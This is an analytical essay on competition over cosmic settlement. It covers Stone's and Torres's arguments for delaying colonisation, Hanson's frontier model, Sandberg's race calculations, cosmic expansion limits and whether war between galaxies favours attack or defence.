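A government can postpone settlement only if nobody else can launch. Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, also wants to hold back interstellar missions. Stone has since described three stages in the competition for the long-term future. In the first, rivals compete to control the Earth, probably through advanced AI or self-replicating machines. If nobody wins, they compete for the Solar System by building a Dyson swarm, a vast cloud of solar collectors around the Sun. They compete for the galaxy only if nobody wins that contest either.

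Stone guesses that the first stage will determine about 70% of the long-term future, the second about 30%, and the third almost nothing. Whoever controlled even part of a Dyson swarm would have far more energy than everyone on Earth, and could block the laser beams pushing a rival's ships. A short head start might be enough, because machines that build more machines do most of their work at the end. In one published plan for a Dyson swarm, the builders mine 99% of the material in the last four years of a 31-year project.

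One reader doubted that anyone would get such a head start, because if a year's delay were that damaging, every power with the necessary technology would begin at once. Another thought that rapid growth on Earth might produce a winner before anyone built in space.

Keeping the galaxy under one law would be easier if one power controlled the Solar System, because every colony could start with the same law and the ruler would only have to prevent drift. If several powers shared control, their colonies would have different goals from the beginning, and Bostrom's plan would require the founders to agree before the first launch.

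### Stone's argument about many independent systems

Stone also argues that settling many star systems could destroy civilisation everywhere, because one colony could start a disaster that no other could stop. One example is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the laws of physics that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Another is a swarm of self-replicating machines built to attack every civilisation they find. If each of 100 billion systems had a one in 10^15 chance per year of starting such a disaster, one would occur every 10,000 years on average.

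To prevent this, Stone wants a system of government that spreads with or ahead of settlement and that nobody can overthrow or avoid. It would need knowledge of every route to a catastrophe, the means to detect any activity that might lead to one, and the power to stop it. Stone compares building such a system to creating a god and concludes that we would probably need a superintelligence first.

Settling a few planets would still make civilisation safer, because the others would survive a disaster that destroyed only one. Ord illustrated the trade-off in reply to Stone with a model in which each planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying only itself and a one in a million chance of destroying everyone. As long as one planet survives, its people can resettle the others.

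| Settled planets | Chance per century of losing everything |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 1% |
| 6 | 0.0007% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 63% |

With these made-up numbers, six planets is the safest choice. A civilisation of a million planets could be as safe only if each planet were far less likely to destroy the rest.

The argument depends on such disasters being physically possible. Stone gives vacuum decay a 50% chance of being possible. If it isn't, colonies can't cause it, so the chance of dying from it can't exceed 50%, however many stars people settle. Another commenter noted that even if vacuum decay is possible, there may be no technology that can trigger it. Stone replies that the list of dangers is probably less than half complete. That is a reason for caution, but it only weakly supports the claim that disaster is nearly certain.

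Several readers thought AI would solve the problem. One argued that a superintelligence would almost certainly exist before any interstellar civilisation, and would control what people could do with matter wherever they settled. Stone answered that the first mission might leave before a superintelligence existed, but accepted that later, faster ships would almost certainly catch up with it. Another reader suggested sending AI monitors with the settlers to enforce the law. This would prevent human-caused disasters, but the monitors would have to stay loyal.

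Ord suggested limiting what most colonies can do. Some could be uninhabited and only gather energy, while others could house people in virtual worlds with no way to affect anything outside. This would suit an AI that wanted resources more than company, since a machine that can't redesign itself is less likely to acquire new goals. But a simple machine would also be less able to repair unexpected damage or resist a rebel neighbour.

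### Torres and Cirkovic on diverging colonies

In the Nautilus article, which assumes that no aliens can compete with us, Torres expects colonies to become enemies even if none of them intends to. Colonists would adapt to different worlds, alter their bodies and minds with technology, and develop their own languages, religions and political systems. Eventually they would understand one another so poorly that some may doubt whether the others are conscious. Each colony would build defences in case of attack, and its neighbours would see these as preparations for an attack and arm themselves too. Political scientists call this spiral the security dilemma.

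On Earth, a government can break the spiral by protecting everyone. Torres argued in *Could the Maxipok rule have catastrophic consequences?* (2017) that only a superintelligent singleton could prevent constant war on Earth. Torres thinks no government could respond in time across interstellar distances. Threats of retaliation would not keep the peace either, because a victim among billions of civilisations might never find out who had attacked it. According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), Torres concludes that we should delay space settlement for as long as possible.

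The astronomer Milan Cirkovic objected in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2018) that Torres treats very different distances alike. He considers delays of minutes or hours within the Solar System trivial, and delays of years or decades between nearby stars comparable to those in ancient empires. In his view, only delays of millennia or more would have some of the effects that Torres describes. The comparison with empires understates the delays between stars, since even Spain's orders to the Philippines usually arrived within a year or two. It becomes more reasonable if the rulers and colonists live for thousands of years.

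Cirkovic also expects aggression and territorial instincts to fade, because they evolved biologically and future minds need not inherit them. This argument is less convincing for competing AI systems, which can meet Lewontin's three requirements for selection without being alive and so could evolve similar instincts. A security dilemma can also arise without these instincts, because it requires only fear.

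His argument about plunder is stronger. Crossing interstellar space takes a lot of resources, defenders can concentrate their forces, and they could destroy much of what an attacker came to take. Even if colonies occupied 99% of the galaxy's stars, about a billion would still be unoccupied, and a colony that wanted more resources would do better to settle one of these. But a colony might still attack to remove a future threat, which Torres argues could be rational if the attacker expected to succeed.

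Cirkovic doubts that colonies would be as varied as Torres expects. A civilisation that wanted to build spaceships would outcompete one that wanted to make paperclips, so strange goals would become rare. But a patient paperclip-maker could build just as many spaceships and pursue its strange goal later.

He objects most strongly to treating diversity as a danger. Future technology will make people on Earth more diverse too, and rivals on one planet can reach each other far more easily than rivals around different stars. If diversity leads to war, he argues, Torres's reasoning would also justify suppressing diversity on Earth. He finds that repugnant, and blames history's worst atrocities on attempts to impose uniformity. Torres could answer that a government on Earth can keep the peace among very different people without making them alike, because it can respond within hours. It could not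 protect a colony 20 light years away unless it had sent police with the first settlers.

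## Races to settle other galaxies

Police who travel with the first settlers can keep order only in places that are already settled. An empty star or galaxy goes to whoever gets there first, so if several powers can launch ships, a power that uses any of its resources for other aims might arrive everywhere too late. The race might also use up much of the resources the settlers are trying to claim. How serious these problems would be depends mainly on how far a ship can travel between stops and how much of the universe anyone can reach.

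### Hanson's frontier model

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) worked out how settlers would behave after a long race of this kind. He uses "oasis" for any place with concentrated resources, such as a star, and "seed" for whatever a colony sends out to found another, such as a self-replicating probe. Such a probe is an automated spacecraft that builds copies of itself from local material. A seed lands at an oasis and grows into a colony, which launches seeds of its own.

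Hanson assumes that nobody can enforce ownership of an empty oasis, so the first seed to land gets it. He also assumes that colonists have different aims, act on them independently and pass them on to the colonies they found. In his model, technology has stopped improving, and the wave of settlement has travelled far enough for selection to determine who is at the front.

The growth of a colony's family depends on three quantities:

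G = R / (C · A)

G is the average number of seeds that a colony delivers alive to the next region. R is the amount of resources the colony has for launching, C is the amount needed to launch one seed, and A is the average number of seeds the colony must launch for one to survive the flight. R rises the longer the colony waits before launching, and A rises with the distance the seeds fly.

The colonists at the very front are those who move fastest without dying out. If x is the distance covered in one generation and T is the time a generation takes, including both growth and flight, their strategy solves this problem:

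maximise x / T, subject to G ≥ 1

Suppose that seeds fly at half the speed of light and that half of those remaining are lost every 10 light years. The table shows how far a colony's seeds can travel before, on average, only one is left.

| Years spent growing | Seeds launched | Distance flown (light years) | Years per generation | Average speed (% of light speed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 40 | 100 | 40.0 |
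| 30 | 1,024 | 100 | 230 | 43.5 |
| 50 | 4,096 | 120 | 290 | 41.4 |

The best of these plans is to wait 30 years. A colony that waited that long but sent its seeds only 80 light years would have four surviving offspring instead of one. However, its descendants would average only 42.1% of light speed and, after a million years, would be about 14,000 light years behind the front.

The same reasoning shows why, on average, only one seed per colony survives at a stable frontier. If G were greater than 1 there, some colonists could launch a little sooner or send their seeds a little farther and still replace themselves. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new frontier. This can continue until G falls to 1, when the number of seeds a colony launches (R/C) equals the number it must launch for one to arrive (A).

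Colonists at the front also wait until growth slows before they launch. In the example, the number of seeds a colony can launch doubles six times between year 20 and year 30, but only twice in the next 20 years. Colonists would also devote a lot of resources to making seeds tougher. If the number of surviving seeds halved only every 20 light years, one in 32 would survive a 100-light-year flight instead of one in 1,024, so a colony could use up to 32 times as many resources on each seed.

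### What happens behind the frontier

Bad luck makes some colonists fall behind, and most of the settled volume eventually lies far behind the front. If colonists behind the front keep their ancestors' priorities, they try to catch up. They find many oases already taken, so they accept poorer ones, stay longer and launch more seeds. Colonists who remain after a launch also want to leave as soon as they can.

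Hanson compares the race to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the tree trunks. Settlers use up whatever supports rapid growth but leave resources that are slow to extract, such as most of a star's light. They build few lasting civilisations, because anyone who stayed to build one would lose the race.

Hanson's later book chapter *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* gives a less bleak account of these regions. A colony might leave a few settlers behind when it launches its seeds. This uses a tiny share of its resources, so competition at the front selects against it only weakly. The settlers could then fill the nearby oases and defend them. What they did there would depend on whatever aims they happened to have, because the race would have done little to select for particular aims.

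Competition would select for certain behaviour at the frontier of settlement, but goals in most of the settled territory could be almost anything. Hanson gave at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would apply well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years.

A strong central government could prevent the race, but only if it acted early. While the home system is still growing or inventing rapidly, it can send ships with more resources and better technology after a colony that breaks the rules. Once its growth and invention slow down, it can no longer catch colonists with a head start.

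### Racing first and pursuing goals later

Carl Shulman, a co-author of *AGI and Lock-in*, replied that the race need not favour settlers who care only about racing. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that begin to expand at about the same time. One wants to create many happy lives, and the other wants only to expand. The first can copy the second's strategy, as in Christiano's strategy-stealing argument. It races at almost full speed to the most distant galaxies it can reach, and only then starts creating happy lives.

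The first civilisation's probes would need extra instructions for what to do after the race. But every probe already has to carry an AI, star maps and a huge technical library, so these instructions might add only a billionth to its stored data. Data storage is a small part of a probe's mass, and Shulman suggested that the extra load might slow travel by one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light years, that would put that civilisation 0.01 light years behind, or less than four days at nearly the speed of light.

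Luck would matter far more than a four-day delay. If chance events typically shifted each side's arrival by a year, the delay would reduce the delayed side's chance of winning a contested galaxy from 50% to about 49.7%.

Cosmic expansion puts all but a limited region of the universe out of reach, which leaves far too little room for selection to make this tiny penalty decisive. In an endless universe without that limit, the penalty would eventually decide the race. After a trillion trillion light years, the slower civilisation would be a trillion light years behind, and its rival would have surrounded it.

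Hanson largely agreed in the comments on Shulman's post. He wrote that a power with a large share of the early frontier could end up with a large share of the unburned resources. To do this, it would have to compete as aggressively as everyone else, and use an oasis for its own purposes only when it was too far behind to affect the race. Hanson thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a person with that much patience.

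Shulman's estimate covers only what it takes to carry the instructions. A careful AI would also want to check that every new colony still had the right goals. If each check took a day, the checks would add about 270,000 years to a journey of 10 billion light years if the probes stopped every 100 light years, but only ten days if they stopped ten times. Shulman's argument is therefore much stronger if probes can make long jumps.

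### Why the side with more resources should win

In *Space races* (2018), Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, studied races between groups that start from the same place with the same technology. He assumed that the groups could turn matter into energy with perfect efficiency.

A group that turns a fraction f of its mass into probes can use the rest to launch them. All the energy in the original mass ends up in the moving probes, so each probe has 1/f times the energy it would have at rest. In relativity, this ratio determines speed:

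v = c√(1 − f²)

Here c is the speed of light. The formula leaves out the fuel a probe needs to stop.

| Share of mass turned into probes | Speed (% of light speed) |
|---|---|
| 90% | 43.6 |
| 50% | 86.6 |
| 10% | 99.5 |
| 1% | 99.995 |

A group can always make its probes faster by launching fewer of them, but the gains soon become small. Going from 50% to 10% leaves a fifth as many probes and makes them only 15% faster.

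If both groups can see each other's plans, the richer one wins everywhere. It sends probes of the same mass to the same destinations as the poorer group and uses its extra resources to make them faster. Suppose one group has 100 units of mass, the other has 120, and each turns 50 into probes. The poorer group's probes travel at 86.6% of light speed and the richer group's at 90.9%. The richer group reaches a galaxy a million light years away about 55,000 years earlier.

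The poorer group could send faster probes to a few valuable galaxies instead. If the richer group found out which ones, it could send faster probes there too and still win them, though it might have to give up some others. The poorer group therefore has good reason to keep its targets secret or choose them at random.

Extra resources also stop helping once both sides reach the highest speed that a probe can survive. Interstellar gas hits a fast probe like a beam of radiation. Sandberg calculates that this would heat a one-metre cube to the melting point of iron at about 99.7% of light speed. Dust may reduce the maximum speed further.

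Sandberg's result supports Stone's view that a contest for the Solar System could decide most of the long-term future. If one power controls most of the Solar System's matter and energy when launches begin, its rivals can do little except hide their plans or hope for luck.

### When it pays to wait

A ship that leaves later can arrive earlier if it is faster. If L is the distance in light years and speeds are fractions of the speed of light, a delay of d years is worthwhile when:

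d < L(1/v₁ − 1/v₂)

Here v₁ is the speed of a ship that leaves now and v₂ is the speed of a ship that leaves later. An improvement from 90% to 91% of light speed saves about 18 days on a trip of four light years, but 12 million years on a trip of a billion light years. For the longer trip, a speed gain of about one part in a billion justifies waiting a year.

Rivals racing to distant galaxies might therefore all wait until their technology stopped improving. The richer side would then win, so the poorer side might do better to launch early and in secret, though a faster ship launched later could still overtake its ship.

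Collecting resources on the way can be better still. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources sends probes straight to a destination 200 light years away at 83% of light speed, and they arrive after about 240 years. A poorer group going straight there could manage only 55% of light speed and would take about 360 years. If it settles nearby stars first and uses their resources for a final dash, it can arrive after 214 years. It wins only if it spends between seven and 40 years gathering resources. The richer group could avoid losing by settling the nearby stars first.

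### Few long jumps or many short ones

In his later chapter, Hanson assumes that no seed can reliably and quickly cross a million light years in one voyage. This assumption is crucial because it means settlers must stop often, which gives selection many generations to work.

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) argue that a civilisation could send probes directly from one solar system to every galaxy within reach. Once a probe is coasting, a farther galaxy mainly takes longer to reach. On arrival, the probe would build copies of itself and send them to other stars. Two or three generations would be enough to settle every star in that galaxy.

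The energy requirements are modest. In one version of the plan, the self-copying part of each probe weighs 30 grams, but the probe weighs 15 tonnes at launch because it carries fusion fuel for stopping. Two probes go to each of 762 million galaxies at 80% of light speed. If a Dyson swarm captured a third of the Sun's light and the launchers wasted half the energy, the swarm could gather enough for all the launches in six hours. If the self-copying part weighed 500 tonnes, gathering the energy would take about 11,400 years, which is still short compared with the journey.

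With so few generations, selection has little time to change the mix of settlers. If two kinds of settler start in equal numbers and one founds 10% more colonies per generation, the faster kind makes up 57% of the total after three generations, but more than 99.99% after a hundred. Settlers moving 100 light years at a time would go through a thousand generations just to cross the Milky Way. With long jumps, the goals of whoever launches first matter far more than small differences in growth.

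Armstrong and Sandberg regard their estimates of dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest part of the plan. They calculate that at 99% of light speed, about 31 probes would have to set out for one to reach a distant galaxy, and they allow for 40. The number needed rises exponentially with the density of dangerous dust, so ten times as much dust would raise it to about 700 trillion. Slower probes are much safer. At 80% of light speed, the plan needs fewer than two probes per galaxy, and ten times the dust would raise that to at most about a thousand. Launching that many would take about four months of sunlight instead of six hours.

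A later online critic thought that probes of this kind could lose to ones that gathered matter and copied themselves in flight. A probe that lands at one star needs tens of thousands of years to spread across a large galaxy, whereas a swarm of copies could arrive everywhere at once. Another reader replied that bringing the gathered matter up to the probe's speed would take enormous energy. The first power could also reduce the risk by aiming several probes at different parts of the same galaxy.

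### How much the race would waste

Even if patient settlers keep their goals, the race could leave them with little to spend on those goals. One participant in an online debate illustrated this with two powers that each own half of a galaxy and compete for a second one. Each wins a share of the second galaxy in proportion to what it spends on the race. If a power spends a and its rival spends b, it ends up with this many galaxies:

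0.5 − a + a/(a + b)

When both sides spend a quarter of a galaxy, neither can do better by changing its spending, and each ends with 0.75 galaxies. If they had agreed to divide the second galaxy without racing, each would have ended with one galaxy, so the race wastes a quarter of the total.

The share of resources wasted depends on the size of the prize. If the two powers were competing for a billion galaxies, both would use up everything they had, but that would be only about a billionth of the total. The waste is greatest, at a third of the total, when the prize is twice as large as what they already own between them. A race in many small steps could therefore be very wasteful, because settlers would use up much of each new prize competing for the next, while a race with one or two long jumps would waste very little.

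Sandberg also expects the waste to be small in most cases. A single solar system's mass could send more than 5,000 tonnes of probes to every star in the reachable universe at about 96% of light speed. The exception is a race between rivals already at the speed limit, where each extra probe raises the sender's chance of winning. The example with two galaxies fits this exception well.

Competition could do more damage by making settlers use resources too early. Sandberg cites an estimate that energy could be worth up to 10³⁰ times as much in the far future, because the same energy would allow much more computing in a colder universe. Settlers who expected to lose their stars to a rival would have little reason to save the energy for later.

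### How much of the universe anyone can reach

Space between distant galaxies is expanding, and under the standard model of cosmology the expansion is accelerating. Distances between galaxies that gravity doesn't hold together will eventually double every 12 billion years. If they were already doubling at that rate, light leaving today would cover about 8.7 billion light years in the first 12 billion years, measured by the galaxies' present distances. It would cover half that distance in the next 12 billion years and keep halving in each equal period after that, so the total would never exceed about 17.3 billion light years.

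Space is currently expanding a little faster than that, which reduces the limit. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts the limit at 16.5 billion light years. The region within that distance contains about 20 billion galaxies. The reachable universe is the part of this region that a probe launched now could ever reach.

A coasting probe can reach much less of the universe than light can, because expansion also slows it relative to the galaxies it passes. It can go farther by stopping to refuel and accelerate again. The table uses Armstrong and Sandberg's figures for a single launch, and Sandberg's slightly older estimate of 15.4 billion light years for the limit at light speed.

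| Launch speed (% of light speed) | Reach with one launch (billion light years) | Bright galaxies within that reach | Reach with frequent stops (billion light years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.0 | 116 million | 7.7 |
| 80 | 7.6 | 762 million | 12.3 |
| 99 | 13.3 | 4.1 billion | 15.2 |

Stopping along the way helps slower probes most. At half the speed of light, a probe that stops once every billion years gains nearly all the extra distance that stops can provide. Settlers could therefore extend their reach without making millions of short hops, which would give selection much more time to act.

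The reachable universe shrinks by about one part in 5 billion each year, or roughly three galaxies, so a delay of 5,000 years would put about a millionth of it out of reach. Ord estimates that the loss would be 0.02% after a million years, about 2% after 100 million years, and about 20% after a billion years. A singleton could therefore postpone settlement for far longer than a few thousand years and lose little, but an AI with rivals would risk losing the galaxies to them.

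The expansion of the universe also limits how long a ruler can stay in touch with its colonies. A signal sent from Earth today can make a round trip only to galaxies within half the maximum distance it can reach. A sphere with half the radius has an eighth of the volume, so for about seven eighths of the galaxies the signal can reach, a reply would never get back to Earth.

### The isolation of galaxy groups

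The Milky Way belongs to the Local Group, which has about 55 galaxies held together by gravity. As the space around the group expands, every galaxy outside it will move permanently out of reach. In *Future Evolution of Nearby Large-Scale Structure*, Nagamine and Loeb simulated this future and found that the only massive galaxy left within reach would be the one formed by the merger of the Milky Way and Andromeda.

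Ord expects the Local Group to become isolated in about 150 billion years. *Future Evolution of Structure in an Accelerating Universe* gives 118 billion years and describes the remaining clusters as "island universes". Before then, neighbouring groups could exchange hundreds of messages and replies, so they would have time to negotiate or interfere with each other.

After isolation, no group can attack, trade with or outgrow another. Each could have its own ruler, and all of these rulers could be singletons under Bostrom's definition. Competition within a group could continue, because cosmic expansion doesn't separate stars that gravity holds together. The smallest stars will burn for trillions of years, so most of the time for using their energy comes after isolation. A goal that survives the race could therefore face no outside competitors for a very long time.

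This forecast depends on dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, staying constant. Measurements from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps distant galaxies, suggest it may be changing. *Does Early Dark Energy Absorb the DESI Late-Time Dynamics Signal?* (2026) notes that if the trend continued, the acceleration could weaken and eventually stop.

The evidence that dark energy changes over time is not yet conclusive. Macpherson and Valogiannis (2026), in *On the potential for inhomogeneities to mimic an evolving dark energy*, simulated universes in which dark energy was constant on average but matter was unevenly spread. One of their 20 simulated observers got results consistent with DESI's. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Dark Energy in the DESI Era*, say the main task is to separate new physics from systematic errors in the measurements.

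If acceleration did stop, settlers might be able to keep expanding without a fixed limit, and Shulman's argument would lose one of its premises. Even then, a civilisation slowed by one part in a trillion would fall a million light years behind only after travelling a billion billion light years, which would take far longer than stars will burn. With a 1% penalty, it would fall that far behind after 100 million light years.

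Dark energy might also change enough to reverse the expansion of the universe. *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025* (Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues, 2025) examines a model in which the data favour a future transition that may end in the universe's collapse. Galaxy groups would then move back towards one another, and rivals that had lost contact could meet again.

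## War between settled galaxies

Once every reachable galaxy has an owner, a power can expand only by taking someone else's territory. Whether competition continues then depends on the offence–defence balance, which compares the resources an attacker needs to take or destroy something with those the defender needs to keep it.

Suppose an attacker needs k units of resources to overcome each unit that the owner of a galaxy spends on defence. An owner that spends a fraction d of its galaxy on defence leaves 1 − d for a conqueror to win, at a cost of k × d. Conquest is unprofitable if:

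d ≥ 1 / (1 + k)

| Attacker's cost per unit of defence (k) | Share of its galaxy an owner must spend on defence |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 100 | 1% |

If attacking a galaxy takes few resources, owners have to devote nearly everything they have to arms, and any that make art or paperclips instead lose their galaxies to those that don't. But if defence takes only a hundredth of the resources that attack does, an owner can use 99% of its galaxy for whatever it likes, and selection between galaxies has very little effect.

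Beren Millidge, who doubted that one AI could leave its rivals on Earth behind, argued in his November 2025 essay *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* that defence takes far fewer resources than attack. Rob Wiblin presented the essay in a 2026 video for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice. Millidge imagines a war between two equally strong civilisations, one in the Milky Way and one in Andromeda, 2.5 million light years away. Each uses the energy of its whole galaxy, has nothing important left to invent, and cannot send anything faster than light.

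### Lasers

An attacker could build a Dyson swarm around each of its stars and fire their combined energy at one target. Millidge estimates the possible power at 10³⁵ watts, the output of about 260 million Suns. Overcoming the Earth's gravity to blow it apart takes about 2 × 10³² joules, which a direct hit would deliver in two milliseconds. Wiblin's figure of a few microseconds is too short by a factor of several hundred. The defender would get no warning, because no signal can travel faster than the beam.

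Focusing the beam is harder than Millidge suggests. Light spreads as it travels, and the radius of the spot it makes is roughly:

r = 1.22 λL / D

Here λ is the wavelength, L is the distance and D is the width of the mirror or array that sends the beam. The table assumes infrared light with a wavelength of a thousandth of a millimetre.

| Width of array | Radius of spot in the other galaxy | Brightness compared with sunlight on Earth |
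|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 29 billion km | 28,000 times |
| 1,000 km | 29 million km | 28 billion times |
| 100 million km | 290 km | The whole beam hits the Earth |

To hit a spot a few hundred kilometres across, an array would have to be about two thirds as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun, not thousands of kilometres wide as Millidge thought. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous critique, also objects that Millidge's array is too small, but its own figure for the width is at least a thousand times larger than its formula gives. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* (2026) concludes that lasers are useless between galaxies. That conclusion depends on an arithmetic error, which makes the spot from a one-kilometre array a thousand times too wide and the light a million times too weak. The beam from an array 1,000 km wide would deliver enough energy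 to blow up the Earth in about 11 hours.

The critique also objects that emitters spread across a galaxy could not stay synchronised during a battle. However, the attacker could fix the schedule a hundred thousand years in advance. The beams would have to reach the same place, but their waves would not have to be in step.

A defender can evade long-range attacks by changing course. When a beam from Andromeda arrives, the information used to aim it is five million years old. Stars move predictably enough to hit, but a space habitat that changed its speed by one kilometre per second at the start of that period would be about 17 light years from where the attacker expected it. A well-prepared civilisation would therefore extract hydrogen from its stars for fusion fuel and live in billions of habitats on irregular orbits.

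The attacker could try to burn everything instead. Melting a metre of iron takes roughly ten billion joules per square metre. A beam of 10³⁵ watts would need about 2.2 billion years to deliver that much energy to every square metre of the face of a galaxy 100,000 light years across. A beam a hundred times as powerful would still need 22 million years, and habitats could move into areas it had already swept. Dust might also help the defender a little. In an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Sandberg said that dust between galaxies is thin, but light crossing the disc of our own galaxy is likely to hit some.

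The critique is right that scattered habitats can't hide, since they give off as much waste heat as crowded ones. This matters little against lasers, because the attacker's information about a habitat's position would be five million years old when the shot landed. The main drawback of scattering is slower thought, because a mind whose parts are light years apart has to wait years for a signal to pass between them.

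### Projectiles

A solid projectile can steer towards a moving target as it gets closer. Near the speed of light it needs no explosive, and a one-gram pellet at 90% of light speed carries more energy than the Hiroshima bomb. But light from its launch reaches the target first.

| Speed (% of light speed) | Energy per kilogram (megatons of TNT) | Journey from Andromeda (million years) | Longest possible warning (years) |
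|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.3 | 5.00 | 2.5 million |
| 90 | 28 | 2.78 | 278,000 |
| 99 | 131 | 2.53 | 25,000 |
| 99.9 | 459 | 2.50 | 2,500 |

The last row is above the speed at which, by Sandberg's calculation, gas between the stars would melt an iron probe.

The defender gets the full warning only if it notices the launch, and an attacker would try to hide launches among its other industry and keep the projectiles cold and dark. If a projectile travels at 90% of light speed, the defender's warning time is about a ninth of the time light takes to cover the distance at which the projectile is first seen. The warning is 111 years at 1,000 light years but under seven minutes at one light hour. The critique gives more than an hour in the second case because it includes the time before the projectile's light reaches the defender. Defenders therefore need sensors and lasers far outside the places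 they want to protect.

Given enough warning, defenders can deflect a projectile instead of destroying it. A sideways push of one metre per second, ten years before impact, shifts it by about 315,000 km. A laser can give this push by boiling material off the projectile's surface, and can blind its sensors so that it can't steer back. The critique argues that deflection takes a lot of energy, estimating about 10²⁰ joules to push a million-tonne projectile aside at 25 metres per second. But launching the same projectile at 90% of light speed takes at least 10²⁶ joules, so by the critique's estimate the defender uses about a millionth as much energy as the attacker.

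### Invasion fleets and infiltrators

Projectiles and beams can only destroy, so to take over a galaxy an attacker has to land something there. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes Millidge on why this is difficult. The ships must carry enough fuel to slow down. A rocket with exhaust at a tenth of light speed needs a starting mass of about 2.5 million tonnes to bring one tonne to rest from 90% of light speed. From 50% it needs only 243 tonnes, but the voyage then takes five million years. A braking ship's exhaust also points at the defenders, possibly for thousands of years.

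Braking with a magnetic sail, which drags against thin gas in space, would save the fuel, but the drag gives off radiation that would still make the ship visible. Any attacker that arrived would face a civilisation with a whole galaxy's industry, while the attacker's nearest supplies would be millions of years away.

Infiltration by a small self-replicating probe is more promising. A one-kilogram probe that doubled its mass every year would weigh as much as a large asteroid after about 66 years. It could then build lasers and attack with a delay of years instead of millions of years. If the defenders caught all but one probe in a billion, an attacker that sent ten billion would still land about ten.

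But each survivor would start with almost nothing, in territory where someone else already owned the useful material. A reader of Overcoming Bias compared this to mould trying to invade an orange that is already mouldy. The reader thought hacking might be the exception, because a malicious program could spread at nearly the speed of light and arrive before any warning did.

### The case for striking first

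In *Colder Wars*, the essayist Gwern Branwen reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2009. He argued that a first strike is tempting when attacks can come from anywhere at once, are each devastating, can't be blocked and can't be seen in time to respond. Nuclear missiles meet these conditions fairly well, and he thought an asteroid or small moon thrown at a planet would meet them even better. If defenders broke up a billion tonnes of ice travelling at half the speed of light, the pieces would keep coming.

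Like Torres, Branwen doubted that fear of retaliation would keep the peace in space, because the victim might not know whom to blame. On Earth, investigators can trace a nuclear bomb from its fallout. An attacker in space could hit the victim with one of the victim's own comets, or with one stolen from a third party, who would then be blamed.

Branwen thought a defending planet would beat any plausible fleet, because it can hold bigger lasers than a ship, absorb more heat and shelter people deep underground. But an asteroid can also carry lasers and armour, and it only has to last until it hits the planet.

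His argument is strong for a civilisation that lives on one planet, but weak for one spread across billions of moving habitats, which no single strike would devastate. Attackers would also find it harder to hide where a strike came from between galaxies, because a projectile moving at 90% of light speed can't turn much, so its path points back roughly to its origin.

A first strike is risky even against a few star systems. According to Korhonen's *MAD with aliens?* (2013), an attacker escapes punishment only if it identifies the right targets, hits them hard enough, permanently destroys the victim's ability to retaliate, and faces no third civilisation willing to punish it. If each of these four conditions has a 95% chance of being met, the attacker still has an 18.5% chance of being attacked in return. To reduce that risk below 1%, it would need about 99.75% confidence in each.

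Survivors are a particular problem for an attacker. Korhonen calculated that five thousand people could grow back to seven billion in little more than 700 years at 1% a year. It would actually take about 1,400 years at that rate, but this is still a very short respite for an attacker that wanted safety for millions of years.

### Much richer attackers and unknown physics

Millidge's analysis assumes two equally strong galaxies. The critique's charge of circularity is too harsh, because attack could have turned out to need fewer resources than defence even between equals. But the analysis doesn't settle what happens when one side has a thousand galaxies and the other has one. If attack takes ten times the resources of defence and the defender uses 9% of its galaxy, the attacker has to use about 0.9 of a galaxy. It gains nothing overall, but it uses less than a thousandth of what it owns, and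 it might accept that loss to remove a future threat or a rival whose values it hates.

Attackers may also lose fewer units if they send a larger force. *Exploring Fermi's Paradox using an Intragalactic Colonization Model* (2024) uses Lanchester's equations, an old model of battle, for fights over settled planets. A force's strength is its effectiveness per unit multiplied by the square of its size, so a defender outnumbered ten to one needs units a hundred times as effective to match the attacker. If the units are equally effective, the attacker wins and loses only 0.5% of its force. The model assumes that every unit can fight at once, which is unrealistic for a whole galaxy but could be true of a single region. Defenders who scattered to escape lasers would then have fewer units in each region.

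In his 2022 post *An Alien War Nightmare*, which *Our Future* reprints, Hanson describes how one of two equal neighbours could gain such superiority. One taxes its interior more heavily and moves the proceeds to the border. The other sees that it would lose and flees or surrenders without a fight. If the winner kept advancing at 2% of light speed, it might take everything its neighbour owned before cosmic expansion separated them in roughly a hundred billion years. Two civilisations could also join forces against a third.

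Hanson's scenario requires that defence not take far fewer resources than attack, so it couldn't happen if defence's advantage is as large as Millidge thinks. But a young civilisation can't be sure the advantage is that large, and might spend much of its wealth on border defences in case it is smaller. If its neighbour did the same, most of this spending would be wasted.

New physics could overturn any of these calculations. A usable wormhole would let an attacker send one end in a small probe and then move an army through it. It would also let the defender move forces across a galaxy in moments, so it wouldn't clearly favour either side. A weapon that destroyed whole regions of space would favour the attacker, unless it also reached the attacker's home. Civilisations that have studied physics for a billion years will probably face fewer surprises than we do, but a single unexpected discovery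 might still change which side has the advantage.

### Civilisations on a single planet

None of the defender's advantages helps a civilisation that lives on only one planet, because an enemy can predict that planet's position millions of years ahead. Wiblin says humanity is at its most vulnerable now, but could probably have backup settlements on random orbits around the Sun within a thousand years.

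Distance gives us some protection for now. Light from the first cities has travelled only about 5,000 light years, so nobody in Andromeda can know that those cities exist. Observers there could have seen signs of life on Earth long ago, but Wiblin takes our survival as good evidence that no powerful civilisation nearby destroys life wherever it finds it. This evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks, because we could not be here to consider it if we had been destroyed.

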